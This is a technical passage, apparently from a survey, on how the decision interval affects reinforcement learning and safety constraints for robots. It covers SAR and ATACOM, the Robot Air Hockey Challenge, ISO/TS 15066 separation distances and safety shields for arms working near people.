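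If the bracket equals 1 unit of reward per second, the two actions differ by 0.02 at T = 20 ms and by 0.001 at 1 ms. A network with errors of 0.005 can usually rank them correctly at 20 ms but not at 1 ms.

The reachability value behaves in the same way. If the cart brakes fully for one interval, its V stays the same. If it accelerates fully instead, V drops by

2vT + aT²,

which is the first section's formula for a late reaction. At 1 m/s this is 42 mm for T = 20 ms and 2 mm for T = 1 ms. A short interval makes a wrong decision less harmful, and for the same reason it makes the wrong decision harder to recognise. A value network that is accurate to 5 mm can tell accelerating from braking at 20 ms, but not reliably at 1 ms.

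Tallec and colleagues' remedy trains one network to learn V and another to learn the rescaled difference A = (Q − V)/T, with A fixed at zero for the action the policy would choose. The learning rates have to shrink in proportion to T. If they shrink faster, the networks stop learning as T approaches zero, and if they shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without bound.

Exploration has to change too, because if the agent takes a random action with some fixed probability at each step, the random actions average out over many short steps. Noise that persists from one decision to the next avoids this.

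The remedy worked well on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, where performance depended little on the interval. The result was less clear on a simulated cheetah, perhaps because the cheetah can also move on its head or back. The proof assumes that V changes smoothly, but V can jump at the boundary between two ways of moving.

Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn the whole probability distribution of future reward instead of its average. The differences between actions' distributions can shrink as slowly as √T, where T is the decision interval. Shortening T from 20 ms to 1 ms then reduces these differences by a factor of 4.5, while the differences between averages shrink by a factor of 20. Dividing by T, as Tallec and colleagues do, would therefore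 overcorrect the distributions. Wiltzer and colleagues propose a different scaling, which they tested on simulated option trading rather than robots.

### Why policy gradients become noisier

Policy-gradient methods try slightly random actions and make those that led to high reward more likely. Park and colleagues derived a lower bound on the variance of this adjustment from the number of random actions in an episode.

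Suppose the policy adds random noise σ·ε_i to each action, where ε_i has mean 0 and variance 1. To decide whether to raise the average action, the simplest method computes

(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N)/σ × R,

where R is the total reward of the episode and N the number of decisions. The sum of N independent terms has variance N. If chance in the environment gives R a variance of at least c even when all the ε_i are fixed, the variance of the whole expression is at least N·c/σ². An episode of length H has N = H/T decisions, so this lower bound equals

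**H·c/(T·σ²).**

A 20 s episode has 1,000 decisions at T = 20 ms and 20,000 at 1 ms, so the bound is 20 times as large at 1 ms. The agent would need 20 times as many episodes to average out this part of the noise. Practical methods such as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, reduce the variance in several ways, but Park and colleagues measured the same growth with PPO on simulated robots.

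Independent noise also keeps the agent close to its starting point. In one of their examples, a point moves at speed 1 for 2 s, choosing left or right at random at each decision, and gets a reward only if it ends at least 1 unit from the start. It ends that far away in about 4% of episodes at T = 100 ms, but in fewer than one in a million at 20 ms. An agent that has to find its way around an obstacle by trial and error has the same problem.

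Some newer methods avoid the random actions in this derivation. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) describes a method that learns a policy without built-in randomness directly in continuous time, because standard methods' performance depends strongly on the step size.

Imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations, has neither of these problems but can still suffer at high rates. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) compared training on actions recorded at 15 and 60 Hz. The higher rate improved one type of policy and made two others jittery. The paper also warns against playing a policy's low-rate actions at the higher rate of the demonstrations, because a 15 Hz sequence played at 60 Hz moves the robot four times as fast, which can violate the motors' limits. In *Tune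 to Learn*, policies moved from simulation to a real robot oscillated less at lower rates, probably because the joints had time to settle before the next action.

### Repeating an action until the state has changed

In Park and colleagues' *Safe Action Repetition* (SAR), the policy outputs a radius d with each action. The robot repeats the action as long as

Δ(s, s_i) ≤ d,

where s_i is the state at the decision and s the present state. The distance Δ is the average change over all the numbers in the state, each scaled to its usual range. Once the state leaves this region, the policy chooses again.

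The "safe" region in Park and colleagues' method is only the set of states in which the policy keeps repeating its action. The name is misleading for readers interested in limits, because the policy learns the region's radius from reward alone and nothing prevents the region from including a wall. On a pendulum, the policy did learn to choose large regions at low speed and small ones at high speed, because the pendulum would otherwise fall and end the episode.

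Averaging also dilutes a change in a single measurement. In the experiments, d was at most 0.5. To leave the largest region, one of the four numbers in the pendulum's state has to change by 2 scaled units, while one of the 111 numbers in the four-legged robot's state would alone have to change by more than 55. Limiting each repetition to 50 ms prevents a long wait, but a cart moving at 1 m/s still travels 50 mm in that time.

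Park and colleagues tested SAR on eight simulated robots at intervals from 0.5 to 50 ms, with eight training runs per setting. Standard policy-gradient methods performed worse at short intervals, while SAR mostly kept its performance and often did best at the shortest interval. At the shortest intervals, SAR needed about 17.6 times fewer decisions than Tallec and colleagues' method, which decides at every step.

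SAR's advantage was clearest when something unexpected happened. The comparison method, FiGAR-C, fixes the duration of each action in advance. When random pushes on the pendulum became more frequent, FiGAR-C learned shorter durations, which brings back the noise of frequent decisions. SAR did not need smaller regions, because a strong push moves the state out of the region. With pushes or noisy actions, SAR outperformed FiGAR-C on most of the robots. These results measure reward, so they don't show whether SAR breaks fewer limits.

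### Variable timing since 2021

Later methods differ mainly in whether anything can interrupt a held action. In *Select before Act* (Nie, Fu and Gao, 2025), the policy decides at every step, separately for each component of the action, whether to repeat the old value or choose a new one. It can therefore interrupt a held value at any step, and one joint can hold its command while another changes. This improved reward and reduced action fluctuations compared with earlier repetition methods.

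Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, went back to choosing a duration in advance, but tested the method on hardware. Their four-legged robot made about 17 decisions per second while standing and up to 50 after a push. Over three walking tests, their policy earned more reward than one fixed at 50 Hz and made less than half as many decisions.

In simulation, the timing of decisions mattered as well as their number. Policies fixed at 20 Hz, the average rate of the variable policies, earned about the same reward on average, but their scores varied much more between training runs, from 21.5 to 31.7, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for variable timing. The robot still can't interrupt a held action, so at 17 decisions per second it can take up to 60 ms to respond to a push that comes just after a decision.

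Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, connect the duration to a limit. Before the robot carries out an action, a safety layer predicts the critical quantity, such as the angle of a pendulum, at the end of the proposed hold:

q + τ·q′ + τ²·q″/2,

where τ is the duration of the hold. If the result exceeds a threshold, a backup controller takes over for the shortest permitted interval. The check therefore becomes stricter for longer holds, but it covers only the end of the hold and not the motion in between.

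The learned policy's average interval was 0.40 s for a pendulum, 0.31 s for a cart with a pole and 0.28 s for a simplified drone. A classical rule for choosing the interval averaged 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08 s. A standard controller with its interval fixed at the learned policy's average lost control of all three systems within 1.1 to 2.4 s on average. Haroon and colleagues conclude that variable timing makes the long intervals safe. But the comparison also changes the controller, and the standard one was designed for continuous time. A comparison with a policy trained at the fixed interval would have been fairer.

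### The best interval for learning and the interval for limits

In the two-car task, the policies with the fewest failures acted every 0.125 or 0.15 s. Even at these intervals, checking the distance only at each decision can miss violations. The cars must stay at least 2 m apart, and each can drive at up to 7 m/s, so they can approach each other at 14 m/s. If they pass at this speed in straight lines, they can come closer than 2 m between two checks and still be at least 2 m apart at both.

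| Decision interval T | Success rate | Largest hidden violation of the 2 m distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | 82.01% | 8 mm |
| 0.05 s | 99.71% | 31 mm |
| 0.125 s | 99.99% | 202 mm |
| 0.15 s | 99.98% | 298 mm |
| 0.3 s | 78.75% | 2 m (a head-on collision) |

These are worst cases, and cars that start slowly may never reach top speed. They still show that the success rate doesn't indicate whether the limit holds between decisions. The interval of 0.15 s gives better policies than 0.025 s, but it could hide a violation almost 40 times as deep.

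Feng and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur between steps and describe an extension that simulates each decision in finer steps. It compares actions by the smallest margin along the way as well as by the value at the end. But when the robot is already moving away from an obstacle, its margin is smallest at the start whatever it does next, so all the actions have the same smallest margin. The extension then chooses between them by the value of the next state.

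With finer checks in training, the agent learns to avoid actions that would break a limit before the next decision. These checks don't help when something unexpected happens while an action is being held, so the robot also needs a faster layer, such as a safety filter, that can override the agent between decisions. The agent can then keep the interval at which it learns best, while the filter runs at the rate the limit requires.

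## Robot air hockey: from a 1,000 Hz simulation to a real arm

In air hockey, two players use round mallets to hit a puck across a table, while air from small holes in the surface keeps the puck sliding. A robot player has to move its mallet fast without pressing it into the table or lifting it off. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which teams wrote agents for this game. The agents played in simulation, and the best three then ran on real arms.

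Two seven-joint KUKA LBR iiwa 14 arms face each other across a table 1.95 m long and 1.04 m wide. The organisers modelled them in MuJoCo with a physics step of 1 ms. The agent acts every 20 ms, so each decision covers 20 physics steps.

### Limits on the joints, the mallet and the links

| Limit | Number of constraint functions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 14 | Within 95% of each joint's range |
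| Joint speed | 14 | Within 95% of each joint's top speed |
| Mallet position | 5 | Inside three edges of the table and within 20 mm of the set height |
| Elbow and wrist | 2 | More than 0.25 m high |

The 95% rule leaves a safety margin. The first joint can turn 2.967 rad either way, but the rule sets the limit at 2.819 rad. At its top speed of 1.483 rad/s, the joint takes 100 ms, or five decision steps, to cross that margin. The height limit leaves far less time, because a mallet moving vertically at 1 m/s covers the 20 mm tolerance in one step.

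According to the Air Hockey Challenge's *Qualifying* documentation, the simulator ignores collisions between the robot and the table. A simulated mallet can therefore sink through the surface without resistance, so an agent learns to respect the height limit only if its training penalises violations or its controller prevents them. On the real table, the same motion presses the mallet into the surface. *Evaluation*, from the same documentation, explains that the tracking controller corrects deviations forcefully, so an infeasible command could damage the table, the mallet or a motor.

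### Turning 50 commands into 1,000 references per second

The agent sends a target for the joints every 20 ms, but the simulated motors need a new torque every 1 ms. Air Hockey Challenge's *Environments* describes the software in between. An interpolator computes a reference position, velocity and acceleration for each physics step, and a limiter changes any reference that exceeds a joint's range or top speed. A tracking controller then computes the torque

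τ = M(q)·q_d″ + c(q, q′) + G(q) + K_P·(q_d − q) + K_D·(q_d′ − q′),

where q_d is the reference position and q the actual one. The first three terms are the torque the model predicts for the reference motion, including gravity. The last two correct the remaining error.

Teams could choose how the interpolator filled the gap:

| Setting | The agent sends | Path between two commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | Straight line, with zero acceleration |
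| 2 | Position | Quadratic |
| 3 | Position and velocity | Cubic |
| 4 | Position and velocity | Quartic |
| 5 | Position, velocity and acceleration | Quintic |
| −1 | Position and velocity | Position and velocity each follow their own straight line |
| None | All three values for each of the 20 steps | The agent's own trajectory |

A cubic matches the commanded position and velocity at both ends, but the joint can exceed a limit in between. Suppose two consecutive commands both set the first joint's velocity to 1.40 rad/s, just below the 95% limit of 1.41 rad/s, and their positions are 28.4 mrad apart. At a constant 1.40 rad/s, the joint would cover only 28 mrad in the 20 ms between the commands, so the cubic speeds it up to 1.43 rad/s halfway and then slows it down again. Checking the velocity only at the two commands doesn't detect this violation.

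The limiter doesn't prevent it either, because it uses the joint's full top speed of 1.483 rad/s. Its rule appears in fancy_gym's *Merge branch 'bruce_port_envs' into future*, a port of the competition's simulator to another software library. The rule caps a joint's speed toward the end of its range at 20 per second times the remaining distance, which is 0.4 rad/s at 20 mrad. This is the barrier condition from the section on safety filters, with γ = 20 per second. The limiter runs every 1 ms, so γ times its interval is only 0.02, far below the critical value of 1. But it measures the remaining distance from the last commanded position rather than the arm's actual position, and it has no rule for the mallet's height.

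Setting −1 produces references that look smooth but that no joint can follow exactly. If a joint accelerates from rest at 10 rad/s², its true position is 2 mrad after 20 ms and 8 mrad after 40 ms. Straight lines between these points have slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 rad/s, so the speed of the position reference jumps by 0.2 rad/s at the 20 ms decision. To follow this jump within 1 ms, the joint would have to accelerate at 200 rad/s². The two references are also inconsistent, because at the start the position reference already moves at 0.1 rad/s while the velocity reference is still zero.

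The resulting position error is small, at most aT²/8 = 0.5 mrad, or 0.5 mm at the end of a 1 m arm. The documentation calls this setting "not proper" but useful against oscillations. On the real arms, the organisers also interpolated position, velocity and acceleration linearly, because the torques oscillated less than with a quintic polynomial. One possible reason is that polynomials amplify small errors. For example, a cubic that moves a resting joint by 0.5 mrad and stops it within 20 ms starts with an acceleration of 7.5 rad/s² and ends with an equal deceleration.

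### Commands or measured states

The competition's rules and code apply the limits to different values. The official rules, *Challenge Details*, apply the joint limits to the position and velocity that the agent commands. fancy_gym's port runs the physics for a whole decision, then evaluates the constraint functions once, on the observed joint positions and velocities. An example in Air Hockey Challenge's documentation also uses observed values. The evaluation server stored constraint values for every decision in files named after the constraint functions, so the penalties probably came from measured states.

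In both versions, the code checks for violations every 20 ms, or at one simulated state in 20. The checks can miss only small height violations. If the mallet's vertical acceleration stays below 10 m/s², a violation that starts and ends between two checks can be at most 0.5 mm deep.

The choice between commands and measured states affects the result more, because measured states include tracking errors. Team Air-HocKIT found that its arm's motion in the organisers' evaluation simulator differed from that in the training version by up to 10 mm, half the height tolerance, from the same starting conditions. Checking only the commands would have missed this difference. The organisers had deliberately changed the evaluation simulator in ways the teams couldn't inspect, such as using a different arm model and adding noise to the observations. Air-HocKIT responded by fitting the masses, friction,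 damping and controller gains in its own simulator to the recorded motion.

### Penalty points and results in 2023

In the qualifying stage, each agent played 1,000 episodes of up to 10 s in each of three tasks: scoring a goal (Hit), stopping an incoming puck (Defend) and moving a puck from the table's edge to a better position (Prepare). An episode received 3 penalty points if the mallet left its permitted region, 2 if a joint exceeded its range and 1 if a joint moved too fast. Slow computation added 0.5 to 2 points, depending on how far it exceeded the 20 ms available. The organisers had also planned a penalty for jerk but dropped it.

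Each type of violation counted at most once per episode, so the score, unlike the costs in Safety Gym, didn't grow with the number of checks. But a violation at a single check counted the same as one that lasted 10 s, and how far it exceeded the limit made no difference.

An agent was rated "deployable" with up to 500 penalty points per task, "improvable" with up to 1,500 and "non-deployable" above that. These limits are lenient, since an agent whose mallet left its permitted region in 166 of 1,000 episodes would still be deployable if it broke no other rule.

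| Team | Main method | Success score | Penalty points in the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Optimal control with learned models | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Several learned policies | 66.2 | 341.0 |
| RL3_polimi | Learned policies and tuned rules | 41.0 | 920.0 |
| SpaceR | One policy trained with a learned world model | 34.4 | 221.0 |
| Organisers' ATACOM baseline | Reinforcement learning with ATACOM | 27.8 | 33.0 |
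| Kalash Jain | Not described | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The ATACOM baseline, which moves the robot along its constraint surface, had far fewer penalties than the leading teams. Breaking a limit adds at least 1 penalty point, so ATACOM did so in at most 33 of 1,000 episodes in any task. But it scored in only 18.4% of Hit episodes, compared with 54.9% for the winner. Kalash Jain's agent had no penalties but never scored in that task.

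RL3_polimi's results depended heavily on the method it used. Its learned defence, which used ATACOM, collected 1.5 points in Defend, while its agent collected 920 in Hit. In their retrospective, Liu and colleagues attribute the team's safety problems to rule-based controllers that worked poorly in situations they had not been tuned for. At first, the team's version of ATACOM with velocity commands kept exceeding the joint speed limits, so the team switched to acceleration commands limited to between −1 and 1. If the unit is rad/s², each decision can change a joint's speed by at most 0.02 rad/s.

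In the tournament, a match lasted 15 minutes, or 45,000 decisions, and the penalties started over every 500 decisions. An agent with more than 135 penalty points lost the match regardless of goals. Air-HocKIT outscored AJoy 52 to 2 in the first round but lost because it had 238.5 penalty points. It then repaired a faulty policy and collected 3 to 17 points per match in the second round.

AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its matches but collected between 54 and 78 penalty points in each, more than the 45 the tournament allowed for a deployable agent. The totals include penalties for slow computation, so they don't show how often its mallet or joints broke a limit.

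### The extra safety layer on the real arms

The organisers ran the top three agents on the real arms after the competition. The agents played two full games, with several goals, but they needed manual tuning, and every team played considerably worse than in simulation.

Simulated time stops while an agent computes its action. On the real system, gathering the observation, computing the action and carrying it out takes about 40 ms, or two decision periods. In that time, a puck moving at 3 m/s, the top starting speed in Defend, travels 120 mm, almost twice its diameter, and a mallet moving at 1 m/s travels 40 mm. According to the retrospective by Liu and colleagues, this delay could make motions that were reasonable in simulation unsafe.

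The organisers therefore added a safety layer between the agent and the arm. Before each action, it checks whether the mallet would hit the table's surface or edges, and whether the arm can reach the required velocity and acceleration. It also adjusts the joint targets to keep the mallet at table height. The adjustment corrects small errors but not large ones or high vertical speeds, because the arm can't change its motion quickly enough.

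The layer also plans 100 ms ahead so that the arm keeps moving smoothly, instead of jerking to a halt, if the agent's next action is late. Each plan places the agent's target at 20 ms and holds a constant velocity for the remaining 80 ms. Normally a new plan replaces it after 20 ms. If no new plan arrives, a mallet moving towards the table's edge at 1 m/s could travel another 80 mm before the plan ends.

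The mallet can absorb some violations. A gas spring supports its metal rod, and a passive joint lets the mallet tilt to lie flat on the table. A foam core adds a couple of centimetres of compression, about equal to the height tolerance. If the arm moves 10 mm too low, the spring and foam can compress instead of the arm forcing a rigid rod into the table.

This protection works in only one direction, so when the arm moves too high, the mallet can lift off and flip over on its passive joint. The safety layer detects a flip with motion-capture cameras, raises the mallet and returns the arm to its starting position. The organisers paused the game for other, rarer dangerous situations. A successful match on the real arms therefore doesn't show that the agent respected the simulated limits.

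### ATACOM in simulation with right and wrong speed limits

In a 2024 paper on ATACOM, Liu and colleagues used the Hit task to test how well the method works with an inaccurate model. The agent chose joint velocities at 50 Hz, and an interpolator turned them into references for a 1,000 Hz torque controller. ATACOM enforced 21 limits: 14 on joint positions, five on the mallet and two on the heights of the arm's links. The researchers trained five agents per setting, each for three million decisions.

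With an accurate model, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. Liu and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to tracking error and the low control rate, but they didn't repeat the experiment at other rates.

ATACOM's drift on curved paths makes the first explanation plausible. If the joint velocities stay fixed during each decision, a mallet moving at 1 m/s on a 1 m arm drifts about 0.2 mm per decision, and with a contraction gain of 10 per second the deviation would settle at 1 mm. This deviation is harmless for a compliant mallet, but it counts as a violation if the mallet is already at its limit.

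The researchers then gave ATACOM wrong values for the joints' top speed, ranging from 50% to 150% of the true value. Agents given too low a value generally had fewer violations than those given too high a value, but they hit the puck more slowly and scored less often.

Joint speed limits matter because several joints have to move together to keep the mallet at a constant height. Suppose one joint is commanded to raise the mallet at 1.2 m/s while another lowers it at 1.2 m/s. If the first joint can raise it at only 1 m/s, the tracking controller cuts the command to that speed and the mallet sinks at 0.2 m/s. It drops 4 mm per decision and, without a correction, leaves its 20 mm tolerance after five decisions. A shorter decision interval would let ATACOM detect the error sooner, but the joint still couldn't carry out the command.

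One way to test the effect of the time step would be to train at 50, 100 and 200 Hz with the correct speed limit and record the violation depth at every physics step. In the competition's simulator, turning off interpolation also has the agent supply all 20 reference states for each decision. Software could then recompute ATACOM's direction along the planned path every 1 ms, which would nearly eliminate the drift without making the agent decide more often.

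### From 87% to 12% and back to 71%

Liu and colleagues also transferred a trained agent to the real arm. It scored in 87% of episodes in simulation and in 12% on the real table. After a further 3,000 episodes of learning on the real arm, which took about 24 hours, its success rate rose to 71%. A conventional planner scored in 30% of episodes, though it hit the puck harder, at an average of 1.23 m/s compared with the agent's 0.97 m/s. The largest constraint violation in the agent's evaluations stayed close to zero.

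The agent didn't improve steadily. After 500 episodes it was worse than at the start, because the value network from the simulation didn't match the real table. To reduce this problem, the researchers had first collected 100 episodes and retrained only the value network. They also updated the networks after each episode instead of after each decision, because learning during play would have taken too much of the 20 ms.

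The decision interval can't explain the rise from 12% to 71%, because it was the same before and after. Liu and colleagues attribute the original drop to differences in how the arm tracked its commands and how the puck moved. A goal requires a precise hit. On the competition's table, a puck 1.5 m from the goal can deviate from a straight shot at the centre by only about 3.6° and still go in. If the puck is at rest and friction is negligible, it leaves along the line between the centres of the mallet and puck, so it misses the goal if the mallet is just 5 mm too far to one side.

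The 10 mm mismatch that Air-HocKIT measured would therefore ruin such a shot but use only half the height tolerance. This helps explain how success could fall sharply while violations stayed close to zero.

| Source of error | Example | Size at T = 20 ms | Size at T = 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocities held constant | 1 m arm, 1 m/s, one decision | 0.2 mm | 0.05 mm |
| Linear interpolation | 1 m arm, 10 rad/s² | 0.5 mm | 0.13 mm |
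| Inaccurate model of arm and controller | Air-HocKIT's measurement | Up to 10 mm | About the same |
| Delay of 40 ms | Mallet moving at 1 m/s | 40 mm | 40 mm, if the delay stays the same |

Joint friction belongs in the third row because it makes the arm deviate from its reference, which can affect both the shot and whether the arm stays within its limits. Uneven airflow mainly affects the shot, because it moves the puck and not the arm. On the real air hockey table, the puck drifted more on the right side than on the left. The conventional planner did worse on the right, while the learning agent adapted.

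The competition organisers also gathered some evidence on these causes by adding one disturbance at a time to the simulator and measuring how often the agents succeeded. Lost puck tracking and airflow disturbances reduced success most, while an inaccurate arm model had little effect because the tracking controller corrected much of the error. However, the real arm may have differed from its model more than the simulated arm did.

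The simulated hit is another possible cause. In fancy_gym's port, the contact between mallet and puck has a time constant of 20 ms and a damping ratio of 0.3. According to the contact equation, a hit at 1 m/s with these values lasts about 16 ms, which is most of the time between decisions, whereas hard objects usually separate within a millisecond or two. A smaller physics step wouldn't shorten the simulated hit.

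### Later experiments with the same task

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) combined ATACOM with OCTO, a general-purpose policy trained on data from many robots. The researchers trained OCTO further on air hockey demonstrations that respected the limits. The policy still violated the limits heavily without ATACOM, but with it stayed within them throughout this training.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) reports the same contrast in simulation between a policy with ATACOM and one without it. It also reports running the ATACOM policy on the real arm, where performance was reasonable despite the differences between simulation and hardware, and the arm stayed within the limits. The simulation comparison doesn't show how much the decision interval contributes.

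Magliano and colleagues achieved harder hits in simulation with their directional version of ATACOM, but such hits would increase the errors that depend on speed. At 2 m/s, the drift from held joint velocities is four times as large as at 1 m/s, and a 40 ms delay corresponds to 80 mm of travel. A test on the real arm would show whether violations stay close to zero there too.

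## People near a robot arm: reaction time and checks over whole intervals

The simulation did not include the real air hockey arm's delay of about 40 ms, because simulated time stops while the agent computes. In reality, the arm and any people near it keep moving during the computation. The implicit safe set algorithm needed 76 ms on average to find a safe action. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot approaching at 1 m/s would come 198 mm closer together.

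A simulation can include the delay by advancing the physics under the old command for as long as the real system would take to respond. Industrial safety rules account for the delay by converting it to a distance.

### The protective separation distance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the *protective separation distance* as the shortest distance allowed between a dangerous moving part of the robot and anyone in the shared workspace. The distance can be fixed or change with the motion. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down or stops in time to keep at least this distance.

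The definition comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification usually cited as ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, which now contains most of the specification's requirements. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the identical British edition, lists Annex L, on the separation distance, as binding. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, by Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), compares the new edition with the 2011 one. Companies that install robots now have to document the response time of each safety function, and the stopping distances if they use separation monitoring.

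*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The table applies it to a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that approaches at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², like the cart in the first section. The robot takes 200 ms to stop once it starts braking.

| Term | Meaning | Reaction time 100 ms | Reaction time 140 ms |
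|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 480 mm | 544 mm |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts braking | 100 mm | 140 mm |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | Unchanged |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | Depends on the sensor | Unchanged |
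| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | About 0.1 mm | Unchanged |
| Sum of the first three | | **680 mm** | **784 mm** |

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* calls this value for Z_r typical. The reserve C can be much larger. For a light curtain that detects objects at least d = 30 mm across, the usual formula 8·(d − 14) gives 128 mm.

### What 40 ms of reaction time costs

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also simplifies the sum so that the role of reaction time is easier to see:

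S_p = (v_r + v_h)·t_react + (v_r/2 + v_h)·t_stop + C + Z_d + Z_r.

v_r and v_h are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. The robot's average speed while braking is v_r/2, but until then both move at full speed. An extra 40 ms of reaction time therefore adds 2.6 m/s × 40 ms = 104 mm to the distance they close before the robot stops. If the robot accelerates at 5 m/s² during those 40 ms, the added distance rises to 216 mm, because the robot is moving faster when it starts to brake, so it travels further and the person walks for longer before it stops.

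The check interval is part of the reaction time, because a person can come too close just after a check. At 2.6 m/s, the gap can shrink by up to 10 mm before the next check if checks are 4 ms apart, 52 mm at 20 ms and 520 mm at 200 ms. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require this calculation to include sensor update rates and worst-case execution times, not average ones.

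A controller can also use the rule in reverse, to find how fast the robot may move at the present distance S. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the limit as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h,

where T_r is the reaction time, a the deceleration and C the reserve for sensing errors. With 680 mm left after subtracting C, the robot may approach at 1 m/s if it reacts in 100 ms, but only at 0.84 m/s if it takes 140 ms. It has to stand still once the remaining distance falls to v_h·T_r, which is 160 mm in the first case and 224 mm in the second.

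### Checking a whole interval

The separation distance at one moment doesn't show how close the robot will come while it brakes. Suppose the robot brakes from 1 m/s at 5 m/s² while a person walks away from it at 0.5 m/s. Both cover 100 mm in the 200 ms it takes the robot to stop, so the gap is the same at the end as at the start, but it is 25 mm smaller halfway through. The first section's formula for the largest hidden excursion, aT²/8, gives the same 25 mm when T is the braking time.

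*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore bases its barrier function on the smallest distance predicted over the whole braking manoeuvre. This minimum can occur only at a few candidate times, so the software doesn't have to search every instant. The prediction starts from the velocities of the robot and the person, and from the person's acceleration. It can be wrong if the person turns round after the robot starts to brake.

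The alternative to forecasting is to compute a *reachable set*, which contains every position that a body could occupy at any time during the interval. If a hand can move at up to 2 m/s and the interval lasts 125 ms, the set is a ball around the hand's measured position with a radius of 250 mm plus the measurement error. The robot's set is smaller for the same speed because its path is known. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes the robot's set as the volume that the arm, its tool and its load sweep through while stopping, and uses one such volume for the whole control cycle.

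The robot may carry out a motion if the two sets do not overlap and the robot can still stop safely afterwards. The sets contain every intermediate position, so there are no unchecked gaps between time steps.

### Thumm and Althoff's shield for a learning arm

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a *shield* on this principle, a safety filter that replaces an unsafe motion with one it has already verified. They tested it on a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person works. Three separate time steps appear in the set-up:

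- The physics step is 1 ms.
- The shield checks the motion every 4 ms.
- The agent chooses a new target for the joints every 200 ms, or sooner if the arm has reached the old one.

The shield therefore makes about 50 checks per action. Each check works as follows:

1. While the arm carries out the current 4 ms of motion, the shield takes the next 4 ms of the path to the agent's target and adds a *failsafe trajectory*, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
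2. It encloses the movement of each link, from the start of that step until the stop, in a capsule (a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end). It does the same for everything the person could reach in that time, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. If no robot capsule meets a human capsule, the arm carries out the next 4 ms of the path.
4. Otherwise it follows the failsafe trajectory that passed the previous check.

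Because the arm starts at rest, it always has a verified way to stop, as the table tennis robot Ace does with its reset trajectories. But the shield also has to allow for a person who can move in any direction.

Testing whether two capsules overlap is fast because it only requires comparing the distance between their centre lines with the sum of their radii. A check took 0.5 ms on average, and the schedule leaves 4 ms for it because the shield always plans one cycle ahead. Thumm and Althoff don't report the slowest check, which a safety certification would require. The schedule also doesn't account for sensor delay. If the measured positions were 40 ms old, the human capsules would have to be 80 mm larger in every direction.

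How hard the arm can brake matters more than the computing time. On the way to a target, the joints accelerate at no more than 2 rad/s², with a jerk limit of 15 rad/s³. The failsafe trajectories may use up to 10 rad/s² and 400 rad/s³, the physical limits given by the manufacturer. With these higher limits, a joint turning steadily at 1 rad/s stops in 125 ms instead of 633 ms. A person's hand can move 0.25 m in that time, compared with 1.27 m during the slower stop.

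#### Two experiments

In one experiment, the arm had to reach random joint positions. In the other, the person blocked the shortest path, so the agent had to go around them or wait. The person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, with the position and starting time randomized. Each agent trained for up to 600,000 actions.

| | Random goals, no shield | Random goals, shield | Person in the way, no shield | Person in the way, shield |
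|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a dangerous collision | About 20% | None | Almost all at first, about 25% later | None |
| Reaching the goal | About 65% | About 65% | Not learned | Learned |

With random goals, the unshielded agent learned slightly faster than the shielded one, but both ended with the same success rate. About 10% of the shielded agent's episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which the shield can't prevent. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the goal. When the person stood in the way from the start, the shield helped the agent learn. A collision ends the episode, so the unshielded agent rarely got far enough to discover a way around the person.

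The success rate doesn't show how much time the shield adds to a task. An episode could last 100 actions, or up to 20 s, so an arm could wait 10 s for the person to leave and still succeed. A factory operator would want to know the average time per task and how often the shield stopped the arm, but Thumm and Althoff report neither.

They also tried to make the unshielded agent safer by letting it act at 50 or 250 Hz and by giving it a large penalty for collisions. None of these changes improved its training. The result for the higher rates agrees with the earlier finding that short decision intervals can make learning harder.

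The absence of collisions is weaker evidence about real people, because the simulated arm had exact measurements of a person whose movements were replayed from a recording, and the proof assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff cite an existing method for adding tracking errors to the sets, and name tests on real robots as a next step.

### Commands that take effect late

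The shield works one cycle ahead along a planned path. A robot that balances on two wheels has no such path, because its motion depends on the forces its motors apply and on how far it is already leaning. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) handle delay for such robots in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*.

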